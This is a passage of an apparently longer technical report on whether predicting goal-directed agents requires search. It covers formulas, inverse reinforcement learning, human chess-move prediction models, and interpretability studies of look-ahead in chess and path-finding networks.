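In a game of Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5 counters, the pile sizes in binary are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Taking two counters from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which have an even number of 1s in every column. This is the only winning move, so a program given the formula and the goal can predict a perfect player's move with a little arithmetic.

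If every column is even, every move loses against a perfect opponent, and the formula doesn't give a move. A bigger limitation is that most problems have no known formula. The courier's problem has one on an open grid, where the distance to the destination is the number of junctions east or west plus the number north or south, but a single closed street can make that formula wrong.

The fixed rule for blocks world is more robust because it works from any starting arrangement. It predicts an agent that wants to finish the stacks and doesn't mind extra moves, but it doesn't reliably predict one that wants to finish in as few moves as possible.

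### Local conditions and the principle of least action

Physicists often describe motion in a way that sounds like planning, as if a thrown ball had compared every possible path and picked the best. They assign each path a number called the action, which is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole flight. According to the principle of least action, small changes to the real path leave the action unchanged, to a first approximation. The real path often has the least action of all the paths that start and end at the same places and times.

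Predicting the ball doesn't require that comparison. Divide the flight into steps of length h, and let x_k be the ball's height after k steps. Changing x_k on its own affects only the step before it and the step after it. Setting the effect on the action to zero gives

x_{k+1} = 2x_k − x_{k−1} − gh²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. If the steps last 0.1 seconds and the ball was at 1.00 metres and then at 1.30 metres, it will be at about 1.50 metres next. The program gets this answer from the last two heights, without ever representing an alternative path. The system has a short description in terms of a quantity that it appears to minimize, and computing its behaviour takes no search.

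Local conditions of this kind also exist for agents. One example is a person living off savings who values each month's spending by its logarithm and discounts that value by a factor of γ for each month of delay. If R is one plus the monthly interest rate, the best plan makes next month's spending γR times this month's. Given this month's spending of $1,000 and a γR of 1.005, a predictor can forecast $1,005 for next month without working out a lifetime budget.

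This works for the saver, who can spend a dollar more or less, but not for the courier, who can't go slightly north of east. Hotz and Miller (1993) draw the same distinction in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*. Economists can estimate models of continuous choices from local conditions, but from a choice among a few options they can infer only that the chosen option was worth at least as much as the others. Economists who studied such choices had therefore turned to solving the whole planning problem numerically.

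Even in smooth problems, paths around the left and right sides of a hill can both satisfy the local condition, although one is much longer. The program also needs a starting point and a direction to apply the condition. If it knows where the path begins and ends but not the initial direction, it has to find one that leads to the end, usually by trial and error in complicated problems. An agent's goal often fixes only the end of the path, so local conditions are most useful once the agent has started moving.

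### Stored totals for new preferences

Ziebart and colleagues' program for taxi drivers scored routes by weighted features. Once a program of this kind has computed the feature totals for a particular way of driving, it can score it for a new driver just by applying new weights.

Successor features are a general version of this idea. For each action a in each state s, the program stores ψ(s,a), the expected discounted total of every feature if the agent takes that action and then follows a fixed policy. If w is the list of weights that a new agent puts on the features, the value of the action under that policy is

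Q(s,a) = w · ψ(s,a)

which means multiplying each feature total by its weight and adding up the results. The program doesn't have to solve the Bellman equation again for each new w.

For example, one stored policy takes the highway, with 7 miles of driving and one left turn. Another goes through town, with 5 miles and four left turns. A driver who assigns a penalty of 1 to each mile and 0.5 to each left turn prefers the town route, with a total of 7 against 7.5. If the penalty for a left turn is 1 instead, the highway is better, at 8 against 9. The program still has to compare the totals for the two stored policies, but this is closer to scoring the courier's four moves than to searching through routes.

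The stored totals belong to particular policies, so the prediction can be wrong if the agent's best policy isn't among them. For example, both drivers would prefer a 5.5-mile park road with two left turns, but the program can miss it if none of its stored policies uses that road. After a new road closure, the stored totals may also describe routes that drivers can no longer take. Successor features therefore help with new preferences much more than with new surroundings.

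### Values from past choices

The β rule can also be used in reverse, to infer differences in value from choices. With β at 1, the courier in the earlier example goes north 44.0% of the time and south 6.0% of the time. The ratio is about 7.4, and its natural logarithm is 2, which is the number of extra moves that going south requires. Someone who has only counted couriers' turns can work out this difference in value without planning a route. Hotz and Miller proved that observed choice probabilities determine the differences in value between options in a much wider class of models. They used this result to avoid the inner loop of Rust's method, which solves the manager's planning problem for every trial value.

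In a simple example, a couple decides each period whether to be sterilized. Sterilization permanently prevents further births, so its value has a closed formula: the discounted sum of what the couple will get from the children they already have. The value of waiting is harder to calculate because it depends on whether a child is born and what the couple decides next period, which depends on the period after that, and so on. The usual method works backwards from the end of the couple's life.

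Hotz and Miller replace these later decisions with data on what other couples did. In their example, the appeal of each option also has a random part, which follows a standard distribution. If a fraction p of the couples in a given situation choose sterilization, the value of being in that situation with the choice still open is

V = (value of sterilization) − ln p + 0.577

where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the random part. If half of the couples choose sterilization, −ln p is about 0.7. If only 5% do, it is about 3.0, because a choice that few couples make must usually be worth less to them than the alternative. The program works out V for next period with a birth and without one, averages the two by their probabilities, discounts the result and adds what the couple gets this period. That gives the value of waiting, and the program never looks more than one period ahead.

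Hotz and Miller applied the method to white married couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey, who could choose no contraception, a temporary method or sterilization. In their model, the benefits and costs of children depend on the children's ages, so the program has to distinguish a very large number of family histories. They judged that solving the whole problem for every trial value would have taken too much computation.

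The method requires the researcher to observe everything that affects the choice, apart from the random part. This rules out a model of job changes in which workers act on private beliefs about how well a job suits them. The environment must also stay the same over time, and the sample must cover every history that could follow, although the program can estimate choice probabilities for missing histories from similar ones. Rust's approach can in principle work with data on only the first few periods, because it computes the later decisions.

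For a predictor, the most important limit on skipping the planning step arises when the rules change. Hotz and Miller say that a researcher can predict someone's response to a new regime without solving the new problem only by finding someone else who already behaves as that person would under it. If yesterday's couriers faced the same closure, the program can use their turns to predict what today's courier will probably do. If nobody has faced it, the program seems to need a planner. If nothing has changed, the program can forecast from choice frequencies alone, using a policy model with no goal. Skipping the planning step is therefore most likely to fail in new conditions, where goals are most useful for forecasting.

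### Recovering goals without an inner solver

Some methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid the inner loop by rearranging the Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The program first fits the values to the recorded choices, then gets the reward by subtraction, instead of guessing a reward and solving for the values. If going north is worth −5 to the courier and the next junction is worth −4, the reward for the move must be −1.

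Choices alone don't fully determine these values. Adding 10 to the value of every move at a junction leaves the choice probabilities there unchanged, so the programmer has to fix something, such as the reward for one action in each state. With the β rule's probabilities and the soft maximum that Ziebart and colleagues used, the remaining values follow from a set of linear equations. Solving them takes computation, but the equations contain no maximum and the program doesn't compare plans.

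The program produces a reward function, which describes what the agent wants. In familiar conditions, it can predict the agent's choices from the fitted values without planning. If conditions change, for example because a bridge closes, the program still has the reward function but no values fitted to the new conditions, so it has to plan, use one of the other shortcuts or wait for new data.

### What the hardness results imply

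The reduction and the complexity results limit how little computation a program can use to predict an optimal agent, but they don't show that it must search when asked for a prediction. Anyone who follows the Nim program's predictions plays as well as the perfect player, so the program fully meets the reduction's requirement. Mathematicians did the difficult work when they discovered its formula. In Hotz and Miller's method, the couples did much of the planning when they made their decisions. With a neural network, the computation may happen during training, as *What networks trained on a planner's moves compute inside* discusses.

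Step 3 of the argument, that solving a planning problem means searching, therefore doesn't follow from the difficulty of planning. The work has to be done, but not necessarily by the predictor or at run time. No amount of preparation yields a small policy that acts well on the problems that Allender and colleagues constructed, but the agents that people want to predict can't solve those problems either. A predictor without a planner has more difficulty with an ordinary agent in a new situation, such as a courier who meets a closure that nobody has seen before and can find a way round it with a few seconds of thought.

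## Predicting people with learned policies, with and without search

A policy model can sometimes predict how a courier will get around a closure that nobody has seen before, if it was trained on enough other closures. To build one, a programmer collects records of situations and what someone did in each, then trains a neural network to give a probability to every available action. For each record, the training program computes −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the action the person took. This is 0.1 if the network gave that action 90%, and 3.0 if it gave it only 5%. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce this number, and repeats this over millions or billions of records. The records don't need to include what the people wanted or whether they chose well.

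After training, the network makes each prediction with a fixed series of additions and multiplications. It takes no longer on a grid with many closures than on an open one, and the programmer hasn't written any step that compares routes.

### Policies that take a goal as input

A goal-conditioned policy falls between a planner and a policy model that ignores goals. It takes the ascribed goal as an input and returns an action without comparing plans. The argument that goal-based prediction contains an optimizer leaves out this option. The courier's 10,000-row table is a simple example, since every row includes a destination. A network could do the same job for a grid with closures. Training data would be easy to collect, because a finished journey shows where the courier was going, and the program can label every earlier move with that destination.

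Such a network can answer questions about combinations of closures and destinations that never came up in training. Because it generalizes from similar cases, it may fail on a closure that works differently from the ones in its records, whereas a planner with a correct map would not.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an early predictor close to this kind, called ToMnet. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. The predicted agents were simulated characters in small grid worlds, some of which moved at random, some followed fixed algorithms and some had learned by reinforcement. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), the agents collected coloured squares, and ToMnet used an agent's past paths to predict its next action in a new scene. ToMnet turns those paths into a list of numbers that represents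 the agent's character and mental state. Nobody labels any of the numbers as a goal, but the list can serve as one because it gives ToMnet information about which squares the agent prefers when predicting its action in the new scene.

ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test. In the original, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. So a learned predictor can account for an agent's beliefs as well as its preferences, at least in simple worlds where it has been trained on many similar agents.

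*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) says that a model of this kind should refer little to the agent's actual internals. Dennett's intentional stance also ignores the internals, but it assumes that the agent is rational, while the paper's model, ToMnet, learns what different kinds of agents tend to do, including random ones.

### Human chess moves

Chess is a better test because researchers have predicted the same human moves with and without search, using far more data. Almost all players have the same goal, so the extra input that matters is their skill. Ratings such as Elo measure this, running from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the best professionals. A rating partly serves the same purpose as the rationality parameter in a goal-based model.

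In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) first tried to predict human chess moves with Stockfish, an engine built to win. They made 15 versions, each limited to a different search depth, and tested them on moves by players of various ratings on the website Lichess. The strongest version was the best predictor at almost every level, even though it played far better than the people it was predicting. This is evidence against treating weak players simply as engines that search less, but a different way of evaluating positions might have given another result.

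McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then took the type of network used in Leela, a self-taught engine, and trained it on human games. The result, Maia, consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900, and predicts a move without searching. The test used 10,000 games from each band, leaving out the first ten half-moves, which players often know by heart, and moves by players with under 30 seconds left. The networks' most probable move was the one the person played in 46% to just over 52% of positions, well above the rate for either engine. Each network was most accurate near the rating it was trained on. Adding a tree search lowered the accuracy.

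Later policy models have improved on this considerably. *Maia-2* (Tang et al., 2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob et al., 2024) introduced Allie, which reads a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model reads text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) presented Maia-3, which uses a network that represents each square of the board separately and has the best overall result so far. The table compares the models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games played in 2022.

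| Model | Parameters | Search | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

The models had different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of network design. It does show that a policy can beat the best earlier predictor that searched while using less than a quarter as many parameters. No model could get close to 100%, because people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position.

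Part of the improvement came from information that a planner would have almost no use for. Apart from a few rules, such as the one on repeated positions, the best move depends only on the current position. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted substantially better when it also received the previous seven positions. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) reports that adding the last 20 moves to a small policy network raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the state of the clock raised it by a further 2.38, to 55.23%. That test used slower games, so this accuracy isn't comparable with Maia-3's. Earlier moves may reveal what a player is trying to do or has overlooked, though they may also just point the network to the part of the board where recent play has been concentrated.

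Policy models can be much simpler than these. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), Zhong, Huang and Greenberg used n-gram models, which predict the next move from how often it followed the same few moves in past games. They built a separate model for each of seven player skill groups. Accuracy fell around the 50th half-move. Recorded games have usually diverged by then, so counting sequences helps less.

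### Adding search to a policy

A search that looks only for good moves will often reject moves that people actually play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, dealt with this by keeping the search close to a policy trained on human moves. If τ(a) is the probability that the human-trained policy gives to action a, a regularized search chooses new probabilities π(a) that maximize

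Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ)

The first term rewards good moves. KL(π‖τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the human policy, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

If the human policy gives all moves equal probability, this is the β rule again, with β equal to 1/λ. Suppose instead that past couriers took the high street 80% of the time and a side street 20% of the time, although the side street saves two moves. The predicted chance of the high street falls to 77% with λ at 10, and to 35% with λ at 1. The λ that predicts best depends on how much the couriers plan beyond what their past turns already reflect.

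Monroe and colleagues report that this approach slightly improves predictions of chess moves. Search also gave a modest gain in the test of latent inference budgets.

Allie's search uses only what its network learned from people. The network was trained on 91 million games to output the probability of each move, how long a person would think, and who is likely to win. A Monte Carlo tree search then explores continuations one at a time, favouring moves that have a high predicted probability and have led to promising positions so far. It explores more continuations where the network predicts that a person would think longer, averaging 50 per move. Over the whole test, the search raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or about 1,800 moves out of 884,049. The benefit appeared at ratings of 2300 and above.

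Search made a much bigger difference when Allie played than when it predicted people's moves. Zhang and colleagues had several versions play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it. The version without search sampled moves from its predicted probabilities, which makes an occasional blunder likely, but a version that always chose the most probable move still only reached 2260. A policy can therefore predict strong players nearly as well as a searching program and still play far worse than they do, because a few blunders lose games but hardly affect average accuracy.

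### Why a player's strength matters

Strong players look ahead and reject a tempting move if it loses a piece three moves later. A policy network may give that move a high probability because it resembles good moves in other positions, and a search can correct this. But a weaker player may well miss the refutation and play the move, in which case the search lowers the probability of the move actually played. So search should improve predictions most for strong players and could make them worse for weak ones.

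*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides the best evidence on the strongest players. Carlson's program takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, has Stockfish evaluate each one, and passes the results to a small network that adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. The network learns from human games how much weight to give Stockfish's evaluations. For players rated 3000 or more, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.2%, and the geometric mean of the probability given to the move played rose from about 31% to 40%.

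To find out how much of this came from search, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the average of −ln p by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900–3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. The version without the evaluations was only about 0.5% better than Maia-3.

Carlson's results also support the proposed explanation. The evaluations improved prediction most, by 41%, when Maia-3's top prediction was a clear mistake and the player found Stockfish's top move instead. When the player chose a different move from Stockfish's, the evaluations made prediction about 4% worse. Weaker players miss Stockfish's top move more often, so the evaluations should do more harm to predictions of their moves.

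It is less clear whether search harms predictions of weaker players. Adding it to Maia lowered accuracy for players rated 1100 to 1900, but Zhang and colleagues report no overall loss for Allie across a wider range of ratings. Carlson's program had no engine evaluations for fast games by players below 2800, so its small gains there are not evidence about the effect of search. Carlson did test weaker players at Go, where search made practically no difference for strong amateurs and improved predictions of professionals by about 2%. A program that can learn to ignore the search is unlikely to predict much worse because of it, which may be why the effect for amateurs was close to zero instead of negative.

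Even for the strongest players, search may help partly because the policy had too little data. Maia-3's training treated all players above 2600 as one group, with no more games than a single 100-point band lower down. A policy trained on more elite games might have learned some of the corrections that Stockfish supplied. The Go results are some evidence against this, because the network that supplied the human policy had been trained with professional games in mind. However, Carlson had only about 40,000 professional decisions for training the adjustments.

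A predictor also doesn't need to search every position. Carlson trained a simple program to guess beforehand where search would help, and it got 82% of the benefit with half the computation. Searching more deeply took about 15 times as much computation and made practically no difference for players rated 2800 to 3000.

A policy without explicit search predicts the moves of most chess players about as well as any method yet built, so a predictor doesn't need to solve these players' planning problem at each move. Adding a planner still improves on current policies when predicting the very best players.

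### Whether people credit others with plans or habits

People also have to choose between predicting from goals and predicting from past behaviour. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, volunteers' judgments fitted a planning model, but the experiments didn't involve agents with habits. A habit is an action that persists because it was rewarded before, even when it no longer serves the goal. In a classic experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, but rats with extensive training carried on. A planning model that included the rats' new dislike of the food would be wrong about the extensively trained rats, while a simple record of their past behaviour would predict them correctly.

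In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether observers allow for this. In one experiment, 264 volunteers watched someone take the shortest route between work and home either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened, and the volunteers predicted which way the person would go. After two trips, 94% expected the person to take the shortcut, compared with 86% after eight. Gershman and colleagues compare this with a study of people in virtual mazes, in which most participants overlooked half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but it suggests that observers may expect people to plan more than they do.

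The volunteers gave more weight to repetition when reminded of habits. One follow-up mentioned that Bob, a commuter, might have formed a habit. In that version, the predicted chance that he would miss the shortcut rose steadily with the number of days he had commuted, then levelled off at about 50%. In a version that didn't mention habits, the number of days had no reliable effect.

Observers expected habits more readily in a different task. A man starts a new job, and someone warns him that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Observers predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doors at home opened clockwise and 41 if they opened anticlockwise. In another experiment, where the doors at home opened anticlockwise, the average was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated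 first. Observers were also more likely to expect the habitual turn if he was distracted.

People may also take their own habits into account. In exploratory results from *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities*, participants who tended to choose unfamiliar options set up a game so that choosing those options would be rewarded.

Human observers therefore seem to use both kinds of model, and to prefer plans when the task is finding a route. We can infer little from these experiments about how much the observers themselves planned. An observer could have seen at a glance on a map that a shortcut is shorter, or could have learned the general rule that people take shortcuts.

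### What a general policy has to know

A network that predicts one person's route home can be very small, but a goal-conditioned policy that works for many goals can't always be, according to a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The theorem covers an agent that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching one junction and then another, or a choice between two sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so the agent doesn't have to be optimal.

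If the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, a program can work out how the environment responds to actions from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a courier can press either of two buttons, and afterwards has to keep trying to lower an unreliable drawbridge. The program offers a choice of goals: press the left button and then have the bridge come down at most 50 times in 100 tries, or press the right button and then have it come down more than 50 times. A competent courier presses the button for the more likely outcome. By changing the number 50 and finding where the courier switches buttons, the program can estimate how often the bridge works.

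Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a bridge that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is still at most about 0.07 at a depth of 1,001. The proof assumes a finite environment whose rules don't change, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

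This limits how short a general policy model can be. A predictor that correctly forecasts competent agents with many different goals can also serve as a policy for achieving those goals, so the theorem applies to it. The same program extracts the world model for every agent and environment, so the policy's description can't be much shorter than the description of the world model extracted from it. Replacing a planner with a goal-conditioned policy therefore doesn't remove the bits needed to describe how the world works. It may reduce running time, which the theorem doesn't limit.

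The theorem doesn't cover every useful predictor. Richens and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to recover anything useful about the transition probabilities from an agent that is only good at goals for the next step. The theorem also doesn't apply to a chess policy trained for a single goal, or to a model of Bob that only stores his usual route.

The theorem also doesn't show that a general policy searches. It is about what someone can work out from the policy's outputs, and those could come from any algorithm. Someone could likewise recover the map from the courier's 10,000-row table by looking up the next move between each pair of neighbouring junctions and seeing which streets are used. The table contains everything a planner would need to know about the grid, but each move still comes from looking up one row.

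## What networks trained on a planner's moves compute inside

A network that predicts a planner's moves well may have learned to plan, or to use shortcuts that usually lead to the same moves. Its predictions alone can't show which, so researchers have examined what such networks compute internally. They have found a chess network that looks several moves ahead and a small network that traces paths backwards from a goal, but also networks that failed to learn a very simple planning task. The clearest example of search comes from networks trained on rewards rather than on predicting another agent's moves.

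A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, which produce numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one fact, such as a later move, from these activations. If the probe does much better on the trained network than on a copy with random weights, the activations probably contain the fact, although the network may not use it. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If this changes the output a lot, the network was using the information in those activations.

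A network is more likely to contain an internal optimizer if it compares several candidates, scores them explicitly, and gives better answers with more computation. The last criterion isn't part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it helps distinguish a search, which usually improves with more time, from looking up a stored answer, which doesn't.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. One of the network's outputs, the policy, gives every legal move a probability. During training, the engine plays against itself, and the training program adjusts the network so that the policy matches each move's share of the search's visits. The policy therefore learns to predict, without searching through positions, which moves a search would favour.

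Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a version of Leela trained on an earlier model's searches. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and its policy reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess without search. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move. To find positions where rules of thumb probably wouldn't be enough, they removed the puzzles that a weaker network could solve and kept only those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second.

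The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice of move much more than the weaker network's, which changed little. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original run. Patching the square where the third move would land, at layer 10, reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the first move's square and the changed square, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. Leela's choice of first move therefore depends heavily on information stored at a square that the player won't move to until the third move.

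Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information travels. Attention heads move information between squares, and one of the network's 360 heads often carries it from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the odds of the correct move by more than a drop in its probability from 50% to 18% would. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. If the third move was a knight move, for example, the researchers stopped the knight heads from carrying information out of the square where the knight would land. Blocking heads in this way had at least as large an effect in 60% of the puzzles with solutions longer than three moves.

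Finally, a probe correctly predicted where the third move would land in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. These results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions with one clear solution. They are weaker evidence about ordinary positions, and the effects were smaller in puzzles where the opponent didn't reply by capturing the piece that had just moved. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several.

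Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied Leela on 609 puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares the two lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low.

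But the mechanism doesn't look like a general search procedure. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the puzzle ends in checkmate, while another head is more active in puzzles without checkmate. Which heads matter also depends on whether successive moves land on the same square. Still, the same head responds to similar patterns at the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses a method instead of storing a separate rule for each depth. Cruz concludes that the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

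Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it doesn't always play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, a middle layer favours the correct move but the final output doesn't. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind, repeated the earlier tests on them, and still found the signs of look-ahead. A probe identified the third move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of those Leela solved.

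Most of the missed solutions involve a sacrifice, and the last layers tend to favour safer moves. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the missed solutions. They also ran these puzzles through the search used in Leela's training. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so a network that predicted the search accurately would have chosen that move too. On these puzzles, the network's look-ahead predicted the planner better than its final answer did.

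Leela's policy therefore meets only part of the definition of an internal optimizer. Cruz's results suggest that it compares at least two lines in some positions, but none of these studies found a score that it gives to each line. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, rates the correct move highest in 97.0% of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected. But they got this figure by giving the network the position after each move as a new input, so it doesn't show that the policy uses such estimates while choosing a move.

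The evidence on computation is also mixed. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the rating was 993 after six layers, 1,082 after eleven and 2,268 after all 15. Most of the gain came in the layers where the look-ahead information reaches the first move's square, which fits the idea that look-ahead makes the network stronger. But those layers also compute other things, and training never required the earlier layers to produce a usable move. The network also can't compute for longer on a difficult position, because it always runs the same 15 layers.

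### How much of a chess engine a network can absorb

Leela's training combines prediction with self-play, so better predictions lead to better searches, which produce better training data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used a fixed teacher instead. They had the engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move would have taken one processor about 8,864 days to produce. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

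The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It reached only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, but the two groups' ratings may also not be comparable. The table shows ratings from a separate tournament between programs and the share of 10,000 puzzles each program solved.

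| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with a search of 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The larger network is rated 412 points below Stockfish, its teacher, so the usual rating formula would give Stockfish about 91% of the points in a match between them. Still, the network can't have reached this level by memorizing positions. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, and almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. A network can therefore learn in advance much of what Stockfish works out by searching, though these networks, trained on this data, did not learn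 all of it.

The network's rating against people includes some help from Stockfish. When several moves win easily, the network gives them all nearly the same score and may switch between winning plans without finishing the game. If its five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, a separate program played the one that Stockfish ranked highest. Stockfish was used only in positions that the network rated as almost certainly won, so it can't explain how the network reached those positions.

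Ruoss and colleagues describe their result as an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm inside a network. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the network approximates Stockfish's estimates, which a different method could also do. They didn't examine how the network computes its estimates. Jenner and colleagues think Ruoss's network may have learned to look ahead as Leela did, since the two networks have a similar design and strength.

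One experiment compared networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Networks with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, compared with 79.5% for eight layers, 81.3% for 16 and 79.5% for 32. If each layer carried out one more step of a search, one might expect networks with more than 16 layers to solve more puzzles. The plateau is weak evidence against such a layer-by-layer search, because very deep networks can also be harder to train.

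The complete chess program does contain a small search outside the network. The network rates one move at a time, so the program runs it on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Like the courier program that scores four moves, it fits the definition as worded but never searches beyond the next move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network to name Stockfish's move directly, without comparing moves this way. It named Stockfish's move in 56.7% of test positions, against 63.0% for a network of the same size that rated moves. Much of that difference seems to come from the amount of training data, because each position provides many moves to rate but only one best move.

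### Tracing a path back from the goal

Researchers can describe a network's method much more completely when the task is simpler than chess. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree is a diagram of 16 points that starts at a root and splits into at most two branches at each point. Given a shuffled list of the links between points and the name of a goal at the end of one branch, the network has to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of new trees.

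The network works backwards from the goal. This is much easier than going forward from the root, because each point has only one link towards the root but may have several leading away from it. The network's first layer labels each point with the name of the point above it. Each later layer can then climb one link, so the network can trace a path of up to five links before it names the next point.

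To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same point at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head provides only that point, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five links, the network kept almost all of its performance.

When the goal is farther away, the network also traces parts of paths from other points at the same time, and joins those that overlap. If this isn't enough, it uses a rule of thumb and favors a branch that doesn't end at the next point, which makes a correct guess more likely.

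For short paths, this network plans without being an optimizer. It uses the goal to work out the next step, and more layers would let it trace longer paths. It never compares alternative routes and doesn't need to score them, because only one route leads back from the goal. The method resembles the formula for Nim, where the structure of the problem makes a search unnecessary. Tracing several partial paths at once is closer to a search, but the network joins them because they connect, not because they score well. A courier's grid has loops and routes of different lengths, so this method wouldn't find the shortest route there.

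### A planning task that prediction fails to teach

A network may not learn to trace a path backwards, even if that is the easiest solution. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used diagrams in which several separate arms of equal length lead out from a central point. The network receives a shuffled list of links and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to name the points on the way from the centre to the goal, and the only real decision is which arm to take.

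Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the networks in the usual way for language models, with the network predicting each item from the correct items before it. Once it has seen the first point on the correct arm, it can get every later point by looking up the next link, without using the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. After the network learns the cheat, only predicting the first point can still train it to trace the path. Getting that point right takes a whole chain of steps, and a partly correct chain gives no better prediction than a guess.

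The networks learned 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new diagrams they did no better than picking an arm at random, which with five arms meant being right about 20% of the time. This happened with transformers, including one already trained on ordinary text, and with Mamba, a different type of network.

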